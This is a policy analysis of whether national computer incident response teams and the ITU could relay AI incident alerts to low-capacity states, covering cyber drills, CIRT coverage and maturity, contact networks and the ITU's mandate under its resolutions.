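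National drills look more promising. The Information Systems Agency of Armenia's *Summary report of the First National Cybersecurity Drill* (2024) describes an exercise the agency ran with the ITU in Yerevan. Over 200 people attended, and the main aim was to improve communication and incident response among government bodies, regulators, telecoms operators, financial institutions and utilities. Most people who would have to act on a notice about Armenia's infrastructure work for such organisations.

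The European Union's crisis exercise of November 2026 involved more senior officials. According to Ta Nea's *Ισχυρή ελληνική παρουσία στην ευρωπαϊκή άσκηση «EU IR 26 (PACE)»* (2026), the Greek team included the cybersecurity authority, the intelligence service, military staff and representatives of the prime minister's office and 12 ministries. They had to work out what Greece should do. A small island state could not spare that many officials for a week, but it might manage an afternoon exercise with its CIRT and one person each from health, police and the prime minister's office.

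### Do drills make teams better?

Analysts probably learn something from two days of practice with an instructor, but the public evidence mostly covers attendance. The ITU's *Highlights* (2026) counts more than 300 participants from over 40 countries at Victoria Falls, lists the activities and says that the drill reinforced regional partnerships. It does not give scores or report whether anyone's skills changed. In July 2025 the ITU and the United Arab Emirates held a session on lessons from the global drill, but it was an hour-long panel by the organisers.

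The rankings are some evidence of skill. Egypt's team had the top score at the 2025 global drill. The response team of CEDIA, Ecuador's academic network, won the regional drill in Quito, according to RedCLARA's *CEDIA takes first place in the ITU’s 16th Regional Cyberdrill* (2026). These teams can evidently investigate an attack, but they may have been just as good before the drills, and a ranking can't show how much the weakest teams learned. CEDIA's team also isn't a national CIRT, so its win is weak evidence of how skilled Ecuador's national CIRT is.

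The ITU may have better data than it has published. Its guide calls for a mission report, the drill results and a summary of a feedback survey within two weeks of each drill. Scenario authors must also match every task to a skill so that the organisers can record how each team did. If the ITU has kept these records, it could check whether teams do better at their second drill. A better study would give the same tasks to teams that wanted to attend but couldn't afford the trip, since the teams that can pay are probably already stronger.

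Even a large gain in skill would be little evidence that a team could relay AI incident alerts, because a team can be excellent at reading logs and still have nobody to answer the phone on a Sunday.

### What a test alert would involve

To test whether a CIRT could relay AI incident notices, a drill would have to add an unannounced message, a time limit, a recorded acknowledgement and a domestic handover. No such test exists, but one could use a notice about a fictional AI model that has helped someone plan a biological attack. That scenario would require the CIRT to reach beyond its usual contacts.

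1. The national CIRT volunteers and gets the health ministry to take part. Both know that a message will come at some point in the next three months, but not when.
2. The organiser sends the notice to the contact details already on file and marks it clearly as an exercise. Some teams get it at night or at the weekend.
3. A responsible person at the CIRT acknowledges it by answering a simple question about its content. An automatic reply therefore doesn't count.
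4. If nobody has answered within an hour, the organiser phones.
5. The CIRT passes the notice to the health ministry. The notice contains a code word, which the ministry sends straight back to the organiser, so the result doesn't depend on the CIRT's own account.
6. The ministry states what it would do next, and the organiser records the time of every step.

The one-hour limit is arbitrary. In a campaign that lasts for days, such as the one in July 2026, an answer the next morning could still be useful. Publishing how long the replies took would be better than publishing only how many teams passed. The records would also show where each notice stopped. A dead email address takes minutes to fix, whereas a CIRT with no contact at the health ministry may need a new agreement between two parts of the government.

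Marking the message as an exercise is worth the loss of realism. People may ignore a marked message or answer it more calmly than they would in a real emergency, but an unmarked warning about a biological attack could cause panic or end up in the newspapers, and no government would then volunteer for another test.

The organiser would learn little about a single team from one test. A team that answers half of all night-time messages has a one-in-two chance of passing one test, but only a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row. The organiser would therefore have to repeat the test, perhaps two or three times a year. Small teams would often fail at night because nobody is working. If two of the four analysts planned for Moldova's CIRT went to a drill abroad, only two would be left at home that week. The organiser could send one test during a regional drill to find out who answers at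 home.

States might refuse to take part if a poor result could embarrass them, so the organiser could tell each government its own result and publish only the totals. Governments might also object to giving overworked staff more to do, but each test would take a CIRT perhaps an hour or two. Nobody would need to travel, so states that can't afford to send anyone to Quito or Victoria Falls could also take part.

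The ITU could also rehearse the handover at its existing regional drills. It could move one table-top scenario to the conference day, while the ministers are still there, and have the analysts explain an AI incident notice to them. The ministers would then have to say who in their government should receive it, and some might discover that they don't know. This would not test whether anyone would answer an alert at night.

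## Which low-capacity states have a working CIRT?

Just under half of low-income countries had a national CIRT in 2024, and there is little public evidence of how many work well. In a survey of 16 teams in developing countries, only one had enough resources, and four lacked reliable phone and email. Most states have a team that could receive AI incident notices, but the weakest teams might not reply.

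### How many states have a team?

The ITU's latest count of national CIRTs, 143 in March 2026, would leave about 50 of its 194 member states without one. That figure is approximate, partly because the ITU's counts disagree. Its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* gives 139 countries with a team, but its report on its strategic plan gives 132 for the same year. The ITU's status list, *National CIRTs world-wide*, also gave 132 in May 2025. Seven countries are unlikely to have lost their teams in the meantime, so the ITU probably updates its lists at different times or counts different things.

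Unfinished teams may explain some of the confusion. In the index, the ITU counts 139 countries with a team and 55 with neither a team nor one in progress. Together these make up all 194 countries in the index, leaving none still building a team, although the ITU was helping several to do so. The ITU's tallies of its own work also vary. Its slide deck *Cybersecurity for Digital Development* (2026) puts the number of teams it has established at 24, while its website names only 14 countries.

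According to the Shadowserver Foundation's *In the Service of National CERT's (revisited)* (2019), 103 national teams were receiving the foundation's free daily network security reports, and together they covered 124 countries. Some teams also covered dependent territories, and a few served a whole region. A state without its own team may therefore still have a team responsible for it.

The regional pattern is clearer than the totals. These are the figures from the status list of May 2025, which includes Palestine, although it is not a member state, and leaves out Palau:

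| Region | States | With a national CIRT | Without | Share with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |
| Americas | 35 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| Arab states | 22 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 38 | 27 | 11 | 71% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 9 | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Europe | 46 | 42 | 4 | 91% |

Of the 62 countries without a national CIRT, 25 are in Africa, and most of the others are in the Americas and in Asia and the Pacific. The share of countries with a CIRT also rises with income. In the 2024 index, it was 46% for low-income countries, 67% for lower-middle-income countries, 70% for upper-middle-income countries and 89% for high-income countries.

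The least developed countries have started to catch up in their overall index scores. In its slides, the ITU singles out small island states as needing more support.

### What the Global Cybersecurity Index measures

The 2024 edition of the index is still the latest, and its information on which countries have a team dates from 2023 and 2024. The ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) sets out BDT's plan to collect new data from August to December 2026 and, tentatively, to publish it in late 2027.

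Each participating government appoints a focal point, who answers 83 questions with yes, partly or no and attaches evidence such as a web link, a document or a photo. ITU staff check the evidence and send their verdict to the focal point, who can accept it or provide more evidence. If a government doesn't take part, ITU staff fill in the questionnaire from public sources and ask the government to correct it. For the 2024 edition, 172 countries had focal points, so the ITU presumably did this for the other 22.

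The answers produce a score out of 20 in each of five areas: law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation. The total out of 100 puts the country in one of five tiers. A country with a weak response team can still get a good total, because points in one area make up for points lost in another. Tier 2, which the ITU calls "advancing", starts at 85, so a country could score only 5 out of 20 on technical measures, the area that includes CIRTs, and still reach Tier 2 with full marks everywhere else.

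The index rests mostly on what governments report, with a check by the ITU. The check should stop a government from inventing a team, but a decree and a website would probably be enough to pass it. The ITU warns that the index doesn't measure the quality of what countries have in place. Its press release on the index, reprinted by IT-Online, describes the 139 teams as having "various levels of sophistication". Even simple counts can be unclear, as the index puts the number of countries in regional CIRT associations at 83 in one place and 115 in another.

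*Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, describes an index from Estonia's e-Governance Academy that records whether each country has a single point of contact for international coordination on cyber incidents. This is closer to what a relay needs. But the index's researchers also work from official documents and websites, so they can confirm that a contact exists but not that it responds. They accept only sources in English, which probably lowers the scores of French-speaking African countries.

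### When does a team count as working?

Having an official national CIRT is weak evidence that a country has a working one. Hountomey and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that AFCERT, Afghanistan's official CIRT, mainly supported cybercrime investigations and did not coordinate incident response, share information or cooperate with other countries. It would need to do all three to relay AI incident alerts.

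A few questions separate a working team from one that exists mainly on paper:

- Has the government formally made the team responsible for incidents across the country?
- Does it have enough analysts, and at least one person who can deal with policy and other parts of government?
- Is someone on duty or on call at night and at weekends?
- Does its budget continue when a donor's project ends?
- Does it have a dependable phone line, email and a system for tracking incidents?
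- Does it know which organisations it serves and whom to contact in each?

A national team can work without a formal mandate. Tunisia's did useful work and built trust before it had formal status, which is a common way for national teams to start. To relay alerts, a team most needs a phone and email, someone to answer them and an up-to-date contact list, and it can do without a forensics laboratory.

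The Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) is a more systematic test. It rates a team from 0 to 4 on each of 44 parameters, which are grouped into organisation, people, tools and processes. At level 0, the team hasn't dealt with the matter. At level 1, staff know what to do but haven't written it down. At level 2 they have written it down, at level 3 management has formally approved it, and at level 4 someone also assesses whether the team follows it.

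Suppose a decree makes a team responsible for the whole country, and its two experienced analysts know whom to call at each power company but have never written the procedure down. On SIM3, the team might score 3 for its constituency and 1 for how it passes on urgent reports. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses SIM3 to define three stages of development. The basic stage requires level 3 for most organisational parameters, so the decree would probably be enough for constituency. The intermediate stage requires level 4 for constituency, so someone would also have to assess the arrangement.

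The unwritten procedure would be a bigger problem. Trusted Introducer, which accredits response teams, certifies only those that score at least 2 on all but two parameters. By March 2021 it had certified 32 of the 393 teams it listed. If both analysts left, the team might also lose its contacts at the power companies.

ENISA expects a team to take one year to reach the basic stage and another four to reach the advanced one. Researchers used SIM3 to score three teams in Ecuador, from government, academia and the private sector. All three were below the basic stage, mainly because they had unclear objectives and lacked experienced staff. An academic team from Ecuador, perhaps a different one, won the ITU's regional drill in 2026. Ecuador's teams may have improved since the assessment, or they may be better at solving exercises than at documenting how they work.

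The main limit of SIM3 for judging a relay is that it can't confirm a team will reply to a notice. A team with a written and approved procedure for urgent reports is more likely to reply, but the sender would still have to call to find out.

### What 16 national teams told researchers

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which promotes projects to strengthen countries' cybersecurity, commissioned the study by Hountomey and colleagues. The researchers received 28 survey responses and kept the 18 complete ones. Three of these came from Trinidad and Tobago, so they merged them, which left 16 teams. They also held ten in-depth interviews with teams and outside experts.

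Ten of the teams were in Africa, and five were in least developed countries. None was in the Pacific islands. "Low-income" doesn't describe the whole sample, since Mauritius, Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago all had a GDP per person above $20,000 in the study's figures. Mauritius also ranked 17th in the ITU's 2020 index, so a small island state isn't necessarily low-capacity.

Only one team said it had enough resources. Eleven said shortages reduced the quality of their work, and four said shortages limited which services they could provide. All but one team had too few staff or staff with too little training. Teams struggled to hire experts because they couldn't pay for them or because their country had too few.

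Ten of the 16 teams had less than $10,000 a year to train their staff. Most of the 16 had less than $50,000 a year for equipment and software, including four with less than $10,000. The teams relied on free open-source tools, which take time and skill to run.

For a relay, the most important finding is that four teams had no reliable phone and email for incident reports, and two had no reliable internet. These teams were organised enough to complete the survey, so those that didn't respond may well be worse off. Some of these problems may have been fixed since, because the study is about four years old and a phone line is one of the cheaper things to fix.

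All 16 teams said they accepted incident reports and coordinated the response to them. Four rated their coordination as advanced, ten as intermediate and two as basic. Nobody checked these ratings, and they are hard to reconcile with the shortages the same teams reported.

Fourteen of the 16 reported medium or high engagement with their country's police cybercrime units, and 14 reported the same with the operators and regulators of critical infrastructure. But half had little or no engagement with national crisis managers. So they could probably pass on an alert about stolen logins at a port, but some might not have a contact for one about a biological threat.

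The study describes finding and keeping qualified people as the most pressing challenge for most of the teams, but it has no figures on pay or on how many analysts leave each year. Some teams keep internal wikis so that they don't lose everything a senior colleague knew when that person leaves. A relay would also have to allow for departures, by sending notices to a shared duty address instead of a named analyst.

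The study also doesn't show what share of the teams' money came from donors, but outside support is common and often temporary. The European Union's Cyber4Dev programme spent €11 million on cybersecurity training and advice, gave priority to nine countries, and was due to last 42 months from March 2018. The ITU's Cyber for Good project supports 34 of the 45 least developed countries and six small island states. In its slides, the ITU values the companies' contributions at $4.35 million over three years, an average of about $36,000 per country per year. These contributions are all in kind, such as training and software, so they can't be used to pay analysts for night shifts.

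The ITU carried out more recent assessments in 2025, but its *Key Insights* lists only the countries, not what the assessors found. If the ITU published even a short summary of each assessment, a relay's designers could see which teams had someone on call.

### Low-capacity states with some evidence of a working team

There is at least some sign that some least developed countries and small states had an operating team. The table draws on the study by Hountomey and colleagues and, for Bhutan, on BtCIRT's own slides.

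| State | Team started | Sign that it was operating | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2015 | Completed the survey | About 2022 |
| Benin | 2017 | Completed the survey | About 2022 |
| Bhutan | 2016 | Presented its incident records | 2025 |
| Malawi | 2018 | Completed the survey | About 2022 |
| Samoa | 2019 | Trained people with academic institutions | About 2022 |
| Togo | 2021 | Completed the survey and charged for its services | About 2022 |
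| Tonga | 2016 | Helped the police with investigations | About 2022 |
| Vanuatu | 2018 | Worked with government agencies | About 2022 |
| Zambia | 2012 | Completed the survey | About 2022 |

This list is incomplete, and most of the evidence is thin. A completed survey shows that someone handled the team's correspondence, but not how quickly. Malawi is the most doubtful case. It gave 2018 as its team's launch date, but the ITU still lists its own project there as unfinished, so the team may have been operating only in a basic form.

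Bhutan's case is the strongest because the records are recent and describe actual incidents, even though the team compiled them itself.

### Togo and Tonga

Togo and Tonga fund their national teams in very different ways. Togo is a least developed country, with a GDP per person of about $1,600 in the study's figures. Its National Cybersecurity Agency has delegated running the national team, CERT.tg, to Cyber Defense Africa, as a public-private partnership. Operators in critical sectors pay membership dues and fees for extra services, and private companies pay for training.

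According to Hountomey and colleagues, this arrangement has made CERT.tg financially independent and lets it hire more flexibly and offer staff incentives to stay. That would solve two of the problems most teams complained about. However, the team started in 2021, so it had not been independent for long when the study came out. The researchers also thank a member of CERT.tg for his insights, and he had an interest in a favourable account.

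Paying members are useful for a relay because the team has a commercial reason to keep their contact details current. A hospital or town council that doesn't pay might be harder to reach, although CERT.tg's mission covers the whole country, including its citizens.

Tonga's team relied more on outside help. A grant from the Internet Society, a non-profit, helped set it up in 2016. APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, helped the staff find training and partners. APNIC also pairs Pacific teams with more developed ones in the region and encourages them to write down their procedures, so that a newcomer can take over when a key person leaves. A small team could otherwise lose much of its knowledge through one resignation.

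By the time of the study, Tonga's team had become important to police investigations and needed to grow to keep up with demand. This suggests that other parts of government found it useful, but also that it might have to divide its attention between casework and an AI incident alert.

The study doesn't give either team's headcount or opening hours, or name an incident either has handled, so there is no good way to tell which would respond faster to a notice on a Sunday. Togo's funding looks more secure, but Tonga may have an advantage because a partner team abroad could help if local staff were overwhelmed.

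### Who could receive a notice where there is no CIRT?

A state with no CIRT would need someone else to receive notices, and in many cases a national cybersecurity agency would be the best choice. In its index, the ITU counts 161 countries with such an agency and 139 with a CIRT, so at least 22 of the 55 countries without a CIRT have an agency, and at most 33 have neither. Some of these agencies may be small policy offices staffed only during business hours, but they should at least understand a notice about a cyberattack.

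The telecoms regulator is another good candidate because it already deals with the companies that run the country's networks. In some countries it is already close to being the CIRT. Hountomey and colleagues note that Egypt's national team belongs to the telecoms regulator, and in Malawi the regulator took part in the survey as the national team. A regulator could quickly ask internet providers to warn an affected customer, but it would have less reason to have contacts at the health ministry.

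A ministry, such as the one for communications or the interior, would have more authority over the rest of government. The ITU also has a contact in most governments, the focal point for its index, but focal points coordinate answers to a questionnaire and nobody has asked them to handle emergencies. Their details may also be out of date. In its 2026 invitation, the ITU told countries that had named or confirmed a focal point since October 2021 that they needn't do so again. When the ITU began collecting data, a nomination could therefore have been almost five years old, and the person could have changed jobs without anyone telling the ITU. The ITU could ask these contacts who should receive notices, but it shouldn't send urgent notices to them.

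Some small states could share a regional team. The Shadowserver Foundation mentions CaribCERT, which had a regional remit in 2019. In the Americas, 13 of the 35 states had no national team on the ITU's 2025 list. One regional duty desk would be cheaper than a night shift in every capital. But a regional team can't give orders to a ministry, and would still need a contact in each country who could act on its advice.

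A more developed team in another country could play a similar role, extending the pairing that APNIC arranges in the Pacific. Its analysts could explain a notice to an official who had never dealt with an AI incident. Governments might object to a foreign team learning about their weaknesses first, so they would have to agree to the arrangement in advance.

A relay could send each notice simultaneously to an official in the country, who has the authority to contact other parts of government, and to a regional or partner team, which has the expertise to explain it. A government could name both in a short letter to the ITU years before it could afford a CIRT.

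## Which contact networks already exist, and what may the ITU do?

Several networks already link national response teams or governments, but each leaves some states out. The ITU has ties to almost every government, but it doesn't seem to run a live channel to CIRTs, and it has no public instruction to relay AI incident notices. Member states have told it to help CIRTs exchange information, within existing budgets and without duplicating other organisations' work. A small relay for cyber incidents might fit those instructions, while one for all AI incidents would probably need a new decision.

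### The UN's directory of contacts

The UN's global points-of-contact directory is the closest thing governments have to a shared contact list for cyber incidents. According to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026), UN expert groups proposed a directory in reports of 2013 and 2015 as one of several "confidence-building measures", steps that make states less likely to misread one another in a crisis. A UN working group agreed to create the directory in 2022. In January 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) invited all member states to name their contacts.

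After four months, by 9 May 2024, 92 of the UN's 193 members (48%) had joined the directory, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). A government joins by nominating someone, so the main difficulty is probably having a person who can answer. UNODA (2024) also asked governments what capacities they would need to take part, which suggests that some expected to struggle.

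The directory should let states communicate securely and directly about incidents, including those that affect critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). But its main purpose is to keep peace between states. If a government sees an attack on its power grid coming from servers in a neighbouring country, it can look up the neighbour's contact and ask what is happening before it concludes that the neighbour's government is responsible.

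A relay of AI incident notices would instead have to warn many governments at once, often on a company's behalf. Because the directory is for states, the developer in the port authority example would first have to persuade a government to send its notice.

UNODA planned to check the contacts with a "ping", a test message used to measure how long a contact takes to respond. UNIDIR (2023) found that only a few of the secretariats running such contact directories did ping tests. It warned that contact details go out of date and advised secretariats to ask for updates regularly or give states a timetable for sending them.

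UNODA set the first ping for 10 June 2024, a date that was public beforehand. Contacts who expect a test will probably answer it faster than they would a real notice at three in the morning. A ping also ends when the contact replies, so it doesn't test whether that person could find the port authority's head of IT. Anyone planning a relay would want to know what share of contacts replied, how quickly, and from which regions.

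The working group that created the directory finished its work in 2025. Its successor is the UN's new Global Mechanism on cybersecurity. UNIDIR held an event in October 2025 on the directory's "smooth transition" and further development, so the plan was evidently to keep it. The transition is a natural time for governments to discuss whether the directory should carry AI incident notices.

But they would have to settle which events count. According to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*, the drafts of the working group's final report dealt with AI as a help to defenders and as a tool for attackers, such as for writing malware. A company losing control of its own model is a different kind of event, since there may be no attacker.

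### FIRST and the regional networks

Dominioni and Hinkel point out that no global network consists only of national CIRTs. FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams, also has members from companies and other organisations. National teams often gain recognition abroad by joining it. Teams responsible for a critical sector can also join FIRST's activities for national teams. That could help with a notice about a biological threat, because a health-sector team would know hospitals that the national CIRT might not.

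FIRST's mixed membership makes it awkward for sending confidential notices. The sender of a notice about an unfixed flaw would want it to reach the national teams concerned, but not every company in the association. FIRST also charges its members a yearly fee, which is an obstacle for teams like the ten in the 16-team survey that had less than $10,000 a year to train their staff.

Regional networks include APCERT in Asia and the Pacific, CSIRTAmericas and the European Union's CSIRTs Network. The Pacific islands also have their own network, and OIC-CERT links teams from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation across several regions. Some networks are much more formal than others. According to Dominioni and Hinkel, they usually aim to share information, build skills and help neighbours.

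Neighbouring teams are more likely to share a language and working hours, and their staff have often met, so they should answer one another faster than they would answer an unknown sender in Geneva. But a regional network of national teams can't have a member in a country without a team, and according to Dominioni and Hinkel, only 43% of states in Oceania and 59% in Africa have one.

AfricaCERT, the African forum of response teams, fills part of this gap. It can act as a "CSIRT of last resort", which steps in when no other team is available, for incidents on networks in the African internet registry's region. It could follow up with an internet provider in a country without a CIRT, but would probably find it harder to reach a health minister.

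Two national teams can also agree to work together directly, usually through a memorandum of understanding. These agreements are often best for fast, confidential exchanges. However, Dominioni and Hinkel find that states generally make them when they already trust each other, so a small state with few partners would get few notices this way.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it is for | Main problem for an AI alert relay |
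|---|---|---|---|
| UN directory | Contacts named by governments, from 92 states by May 2024 | Direct communication between states about cyber incidents | A company needs a government to send its notice |
| FIRST | National, company and other response teams | Exchanging information and building trust | Confidential notices must not go to everyone |
| Regional networks | Teams in one region or group of states | Sharing information, training and mutual help | Few members where few states have a team |
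| Agreements between two teams | Two national CIRTs | Fast, confidential exchange | Usually needs existing trust |
| ITU | Governments and the CIRTs it works with | Assessments, projects, training and drills | No apparent live channel |

### Why a team might not cooperate

Teams in the same network don't always answer each other. Dominioni and Hinkel found that some national teams hold back because their governments disagree over foreign policy, or because they treat incident data as a national security matter. Some share information only if they get something in return. Others may answer a request for help only once the incident is spreading to their own constituency.

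Teams also face more ordinary obstacles. They speak different languages, work under different privacy laws and classify incidents in different ways. Staff leave soon after their foreign colleagues have got to know them. Some national teams have no contact with their own foreign ministry. If a relay used the UN directory and a government's contact there were a diplomat, a notice might reach the foreign ministry but never get to the CIRT.

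Dominioni and Hinkel drew on interviews and surveys with 12 national teams, the ITU, AfricaCERT and FIRST in the summer of 2025. None of the 12 teams came from a least developed country, so the study may give too much weight to distrust and too little to problems like an unreliable phone line.

Relaying a notice should also require less trust than asking for help, because the recipient gets useful information and sends back only an acknowledgement. But a team might still doubt a warning from a rival country's AI company, or worry that replying would reveal which software its government uses.

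A network can also exclude a team for political reasons. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A relay that used only FIRST would not have reached those teams. This could hurt other countries as well. If an AI agent attacked a hospital abroad from hijacked servers in Minsk, the Belarusian national team might be best placed to get those servers shut down.

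The UN directory and the ITU are open to all member states, whatever the relations between those states. Dominioni and Hinkel, writing for a UN institute, surveyed or interviewed Russia's national team three years after the suspension.

However, a sender that tells every government about an unfixed flaw also tells the governments most likely to exploit it. It could write only to the states that use the affected system, but somebody would have to draw up the list, and a government left off it would suspect a political motive. It might be better to send all states a short general notice and give the technical details only to those with systems to repair.

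### What the ITU has that these networks lack

The ITU's main advantage is that it already deals with governments that have no response team and are not represented in FIRST. It contacts them through its drill invitations and the focal points for its cybersecurity index.

The ITU also has regional offices. At its 2025 development conference in Baku, member states noted that these offices can be particularly helpful before and after emergencies because they are close to the countries affected (Resolution 34, on disaster communications, in the ITU's report of the conference). If a CIRT didn't acknowledge a notice, someone in the regional office might know an official who could find out why in person.

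The Baku conference also passed a new resolution to strengthen the regional offices. According to the Internet Society's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Summary Issues Matrix* (2025), the resolution's main goals are a scheme to speed up regional projects, more partnerships and help from an ITU digital transformation lab. Any extra staff for this work would not necessarily be on call at weekends.

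The ITU comes closest to running something like a relay in its work on disaster warnings. It leads the work on spreading warnings in Early Warnings for All, a UN disaster initiative. Its Radiocommunication Bureau keeps a database of emergency contacts, which can also list the radio frequencies available for relief work. The ITU also has a standard for the Common Alerting Protocol, a digital format for emergency warnings that different systems can read.

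The designers of a relay could learn from all of these systems but copy only part of them. Flood warnings usually come from a public agency in the affected country, and the hard part is reaching people in the flood's path. An AI incident notice would often come from a foreign company, and it might be hardest to find the one official who can act on it. The contacts in the radio database also probably know more about satellite links than about stolen passwords.

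None of the ITU's work on CIRTs seems to include a live alert channel. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the ITU gave regulators and policymakers an online platform, the Global Network Resiliency Platform, for sharing information and good practice. Such a platform is useful when people have time to read it, but users don't have to acknowledge what is posted.

The ITU's agreement with the Dubai Electronic Security Center similarly provides for research, policy recommendations and practical guidance on threats to digital infrastructure, including cyber incidents (WAM, *Dubai Electronic Security Center, ITU sign agreement to strengthen digital resilience*, 2026). So the ITU appears to reach CIRTs through letters, invitations, workshops and projects. To run a relay, it would have to build a real-time alert channel or use another organization's.

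### What member states have told the ITU to do

Three ITU conferences have adopted the main resolutions on CIRTs. Each resolution starts with background statements, followed by decisions and instructions. A phrase in the background statements can support an argument for relaying AI incident alerts, but it doesn't assign that task to anyone.

In *Resolution 58* (2024), from the ITU's standardization assembly, member states note that a national CIRT can provide "a single point of contact" between countries, which a relay needs. But they mention this as one benefit of having a CIRT and don't require any team to answer messages from abroad.

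Under the resolution's more modest instructions, the ITU should help create or improve a national CIRT when a government asks, and develop tools that help teams share information for incident response. The heads of its standardization and development bureaus should make it easier for national CIRTs to exchange information "within an appropriate framework", a phrase the resolution does not define. A standard template for AI-related cyber incident notices could plausibly count as one of the information-sharing tools.

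The two bureaus must also provide support within existing budgets. Those budgets would cover a template or a contact list, but probably not a staffed desk, because the ITU would need at least five people to keep one on duty around the clock. It could save money by having an automated system send the notices and a few staff take turns on call.

**Resolution 130** (2022) sets the wider limits on what the ITU may do, because it comes from the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body. In it, member states tell the ITU to concentrate on the technical and development aspects of cybersecurity. They exclude areas related to how states apply "legal or policy principles" on national defence, national security, content and cybercrime, which they regard as sovereign matters.

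The ITU could reasonably treat passing on a warning about the port authority's stolen logins as technical assistance, which would fall outside that exclusion. The logins are evidence of a crime, but the warning only helps the port close a security hole and doesn't tell the government how to apply its criminal law.

A notice that a chatbot had helped someone work towards a biological weapon is much harder to fit within the ITU's mandate, because the danger lies outside the network and most governments would treat it as a matter of national security. The ITU could argue that it was only relaying the message, but some member states would probably still object. Because the ITU depends on their agreement, it might prefer to avoid that dispute during an emergency.

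Resolution 130 directs the ITU to consider how emerging technologies affect cybersecurity. This mandate covers AI that breaks into computers better than AI that causes harm in other ways. Agarwal and Nene seem to have read it similarly, since they wrote that it could be "extended" to AI incidents beyond cybersecurity.

Other parts of the resolution would affect how a relay worked. Member states describe the ITU as an "information-sharing platform" in the sense of a place to find out about cybersecurity projects and initiatives, not a channel for urgent warnings. They also tell it to take care not to duplicate other organisations' work. BDT has to run its projects with existing resources, although it may seek more money, equipment or staff from partners. The ITU Council would have to approve any memorandum of understanding the Secretary-General wanted with another international organisation.

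**Resolution 69**, from the ITU's development conference, deals most directly with national CIRTs. The ITU's *Resolution 69* (2022) was about creating these teams and cooperation among them. Member states revised it at the 2025 conference and added "and enhancement" to the title, as the ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Final Report* (2025) shows.

The broader title is a small but useful change, because a relay depends on teams that already exist, and enhancing a team could mean giving it a duty phone and an up-to-date list of hospitals. But the new title is no evidence that member states wanted BDT to send alerts.

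They also revised Resolution 45, on cooperation in cybersecurity. The Internet Society's list of changes includes training, sharing information about new technologies such as AI, and preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, but it doesn't include a new channel for alerts.

### What the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference changed

It isn't publicly clear whether the Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026 changed the ITU's cybersecurity mandate. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's official decisions. The ITU posted a provisional version of the Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users could open it. In its closing announcement, the ITU didn't explain how governments had settled their disputes over its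 role in running the internet.

For now, the 2022 text of Resolution 130 is the best guide to what the ITU may do. The public list of priorities adds little. It includes emergency and disaster systems "for all hazards", but governments probably had storms and earthquakes in mind, because the list reported by IT-Online pairs that priority with finding out where humanitarian workers urgently need a connection. A generous reading could also count a dangerous AI system as a hazard.

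The conference also approved the ITU's strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026). Any relay that needed a new budget line would have to fit into those plans or be funded by a donor.

The ITU's leadership may offer some support for relaying AI incident alerts. Member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes, and her priorities include promoting cybersecurity, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). She can push the ITU to use its existing powers better, but she can't change its mandate.

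The 48-member Council oversees the ITU's work until the next regular Plenipotentiary Conference, due in 2030, so it would be the obvious place to seek approval for a trial. The states with most to gain would have few votes there. Business News This Week's list of Council members for 2027–2030 includes only three least developed countries (Rwanda, Senegal and Tanzania) and no Pacific island states.

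### The case for a larger ITU role

The strongest argument for involving the ITU is that states which can't afford FIRST, have no regional team and never answer the UN's pings may still have an official who knows the ITU. Leaving these states out would also put others at risk. In Resolution 58, member states note that attackers could use the networks of less-prepared countries to strike other countries. A warning that helps a small state secure its servers may therefore protect others too.

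According to CADE, the drafts of the UN working group's final report recorded states' concern that they could be more vulnerable if they lacked awareness and the capacity to detect and respond to attacks. The states also encouraged more cooperation among response teams.

Some of the pressure for a bigger ITU role comes from organizations outside government. Before the 2025 conference, the ITU-APT Foundation of India (IAFI) proposed amendments to Resolution 69 to help developing countries cope with new cyber threats. It hoped that governments in Asia and the Pacific would adopt them as a common proposal. IAFI argued for more effective support for CIRTs but did not specifically call for an AI alert relay.

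The argument about reach is weakened by the fact that the ITU may have contacts in a government without being able to reach an official there at any hour. It would have to spend a year or so asking each state for a proper duty contact before its reach gave it much of an advantage.

### The case against duplication

The Internet Society, the non-profit whose grant helped set up Tonga's team, is the clearest public opponent of a wider mandate. It takes part in the ITU's work as a member but cannot vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supports ITU help with cybersecurity skills as long as this remains technical assistance, but opposes work that duplicates or conflicts with other UN processes or the technical community's efforts.

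It also opposed making cybersecurity a "thematic priority" in the ITU's strategic plan and expanding the ITU's mandate in UN discussions on the subject. The plan for 2024–2027 already has a priority for "inclusive, safe and secure" infrastructure and services, so adding one for cybersecurity would have been a smaller change than it sounds. But a separate priority could have made it easier to argue for new programmes and more money.

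This reflects a disagreement about who should run the internet. The Internet Society wants engineers, companies and civil society to share decisions with governments, but only governments vote at the ITU's main conference. It fears that a series of reasonable-looking resolutions could gradually move control to the ITU. On AI, it similarly supports ITU studies that stay within the ITU's technical remit and don't repeat work being done elsewhere.

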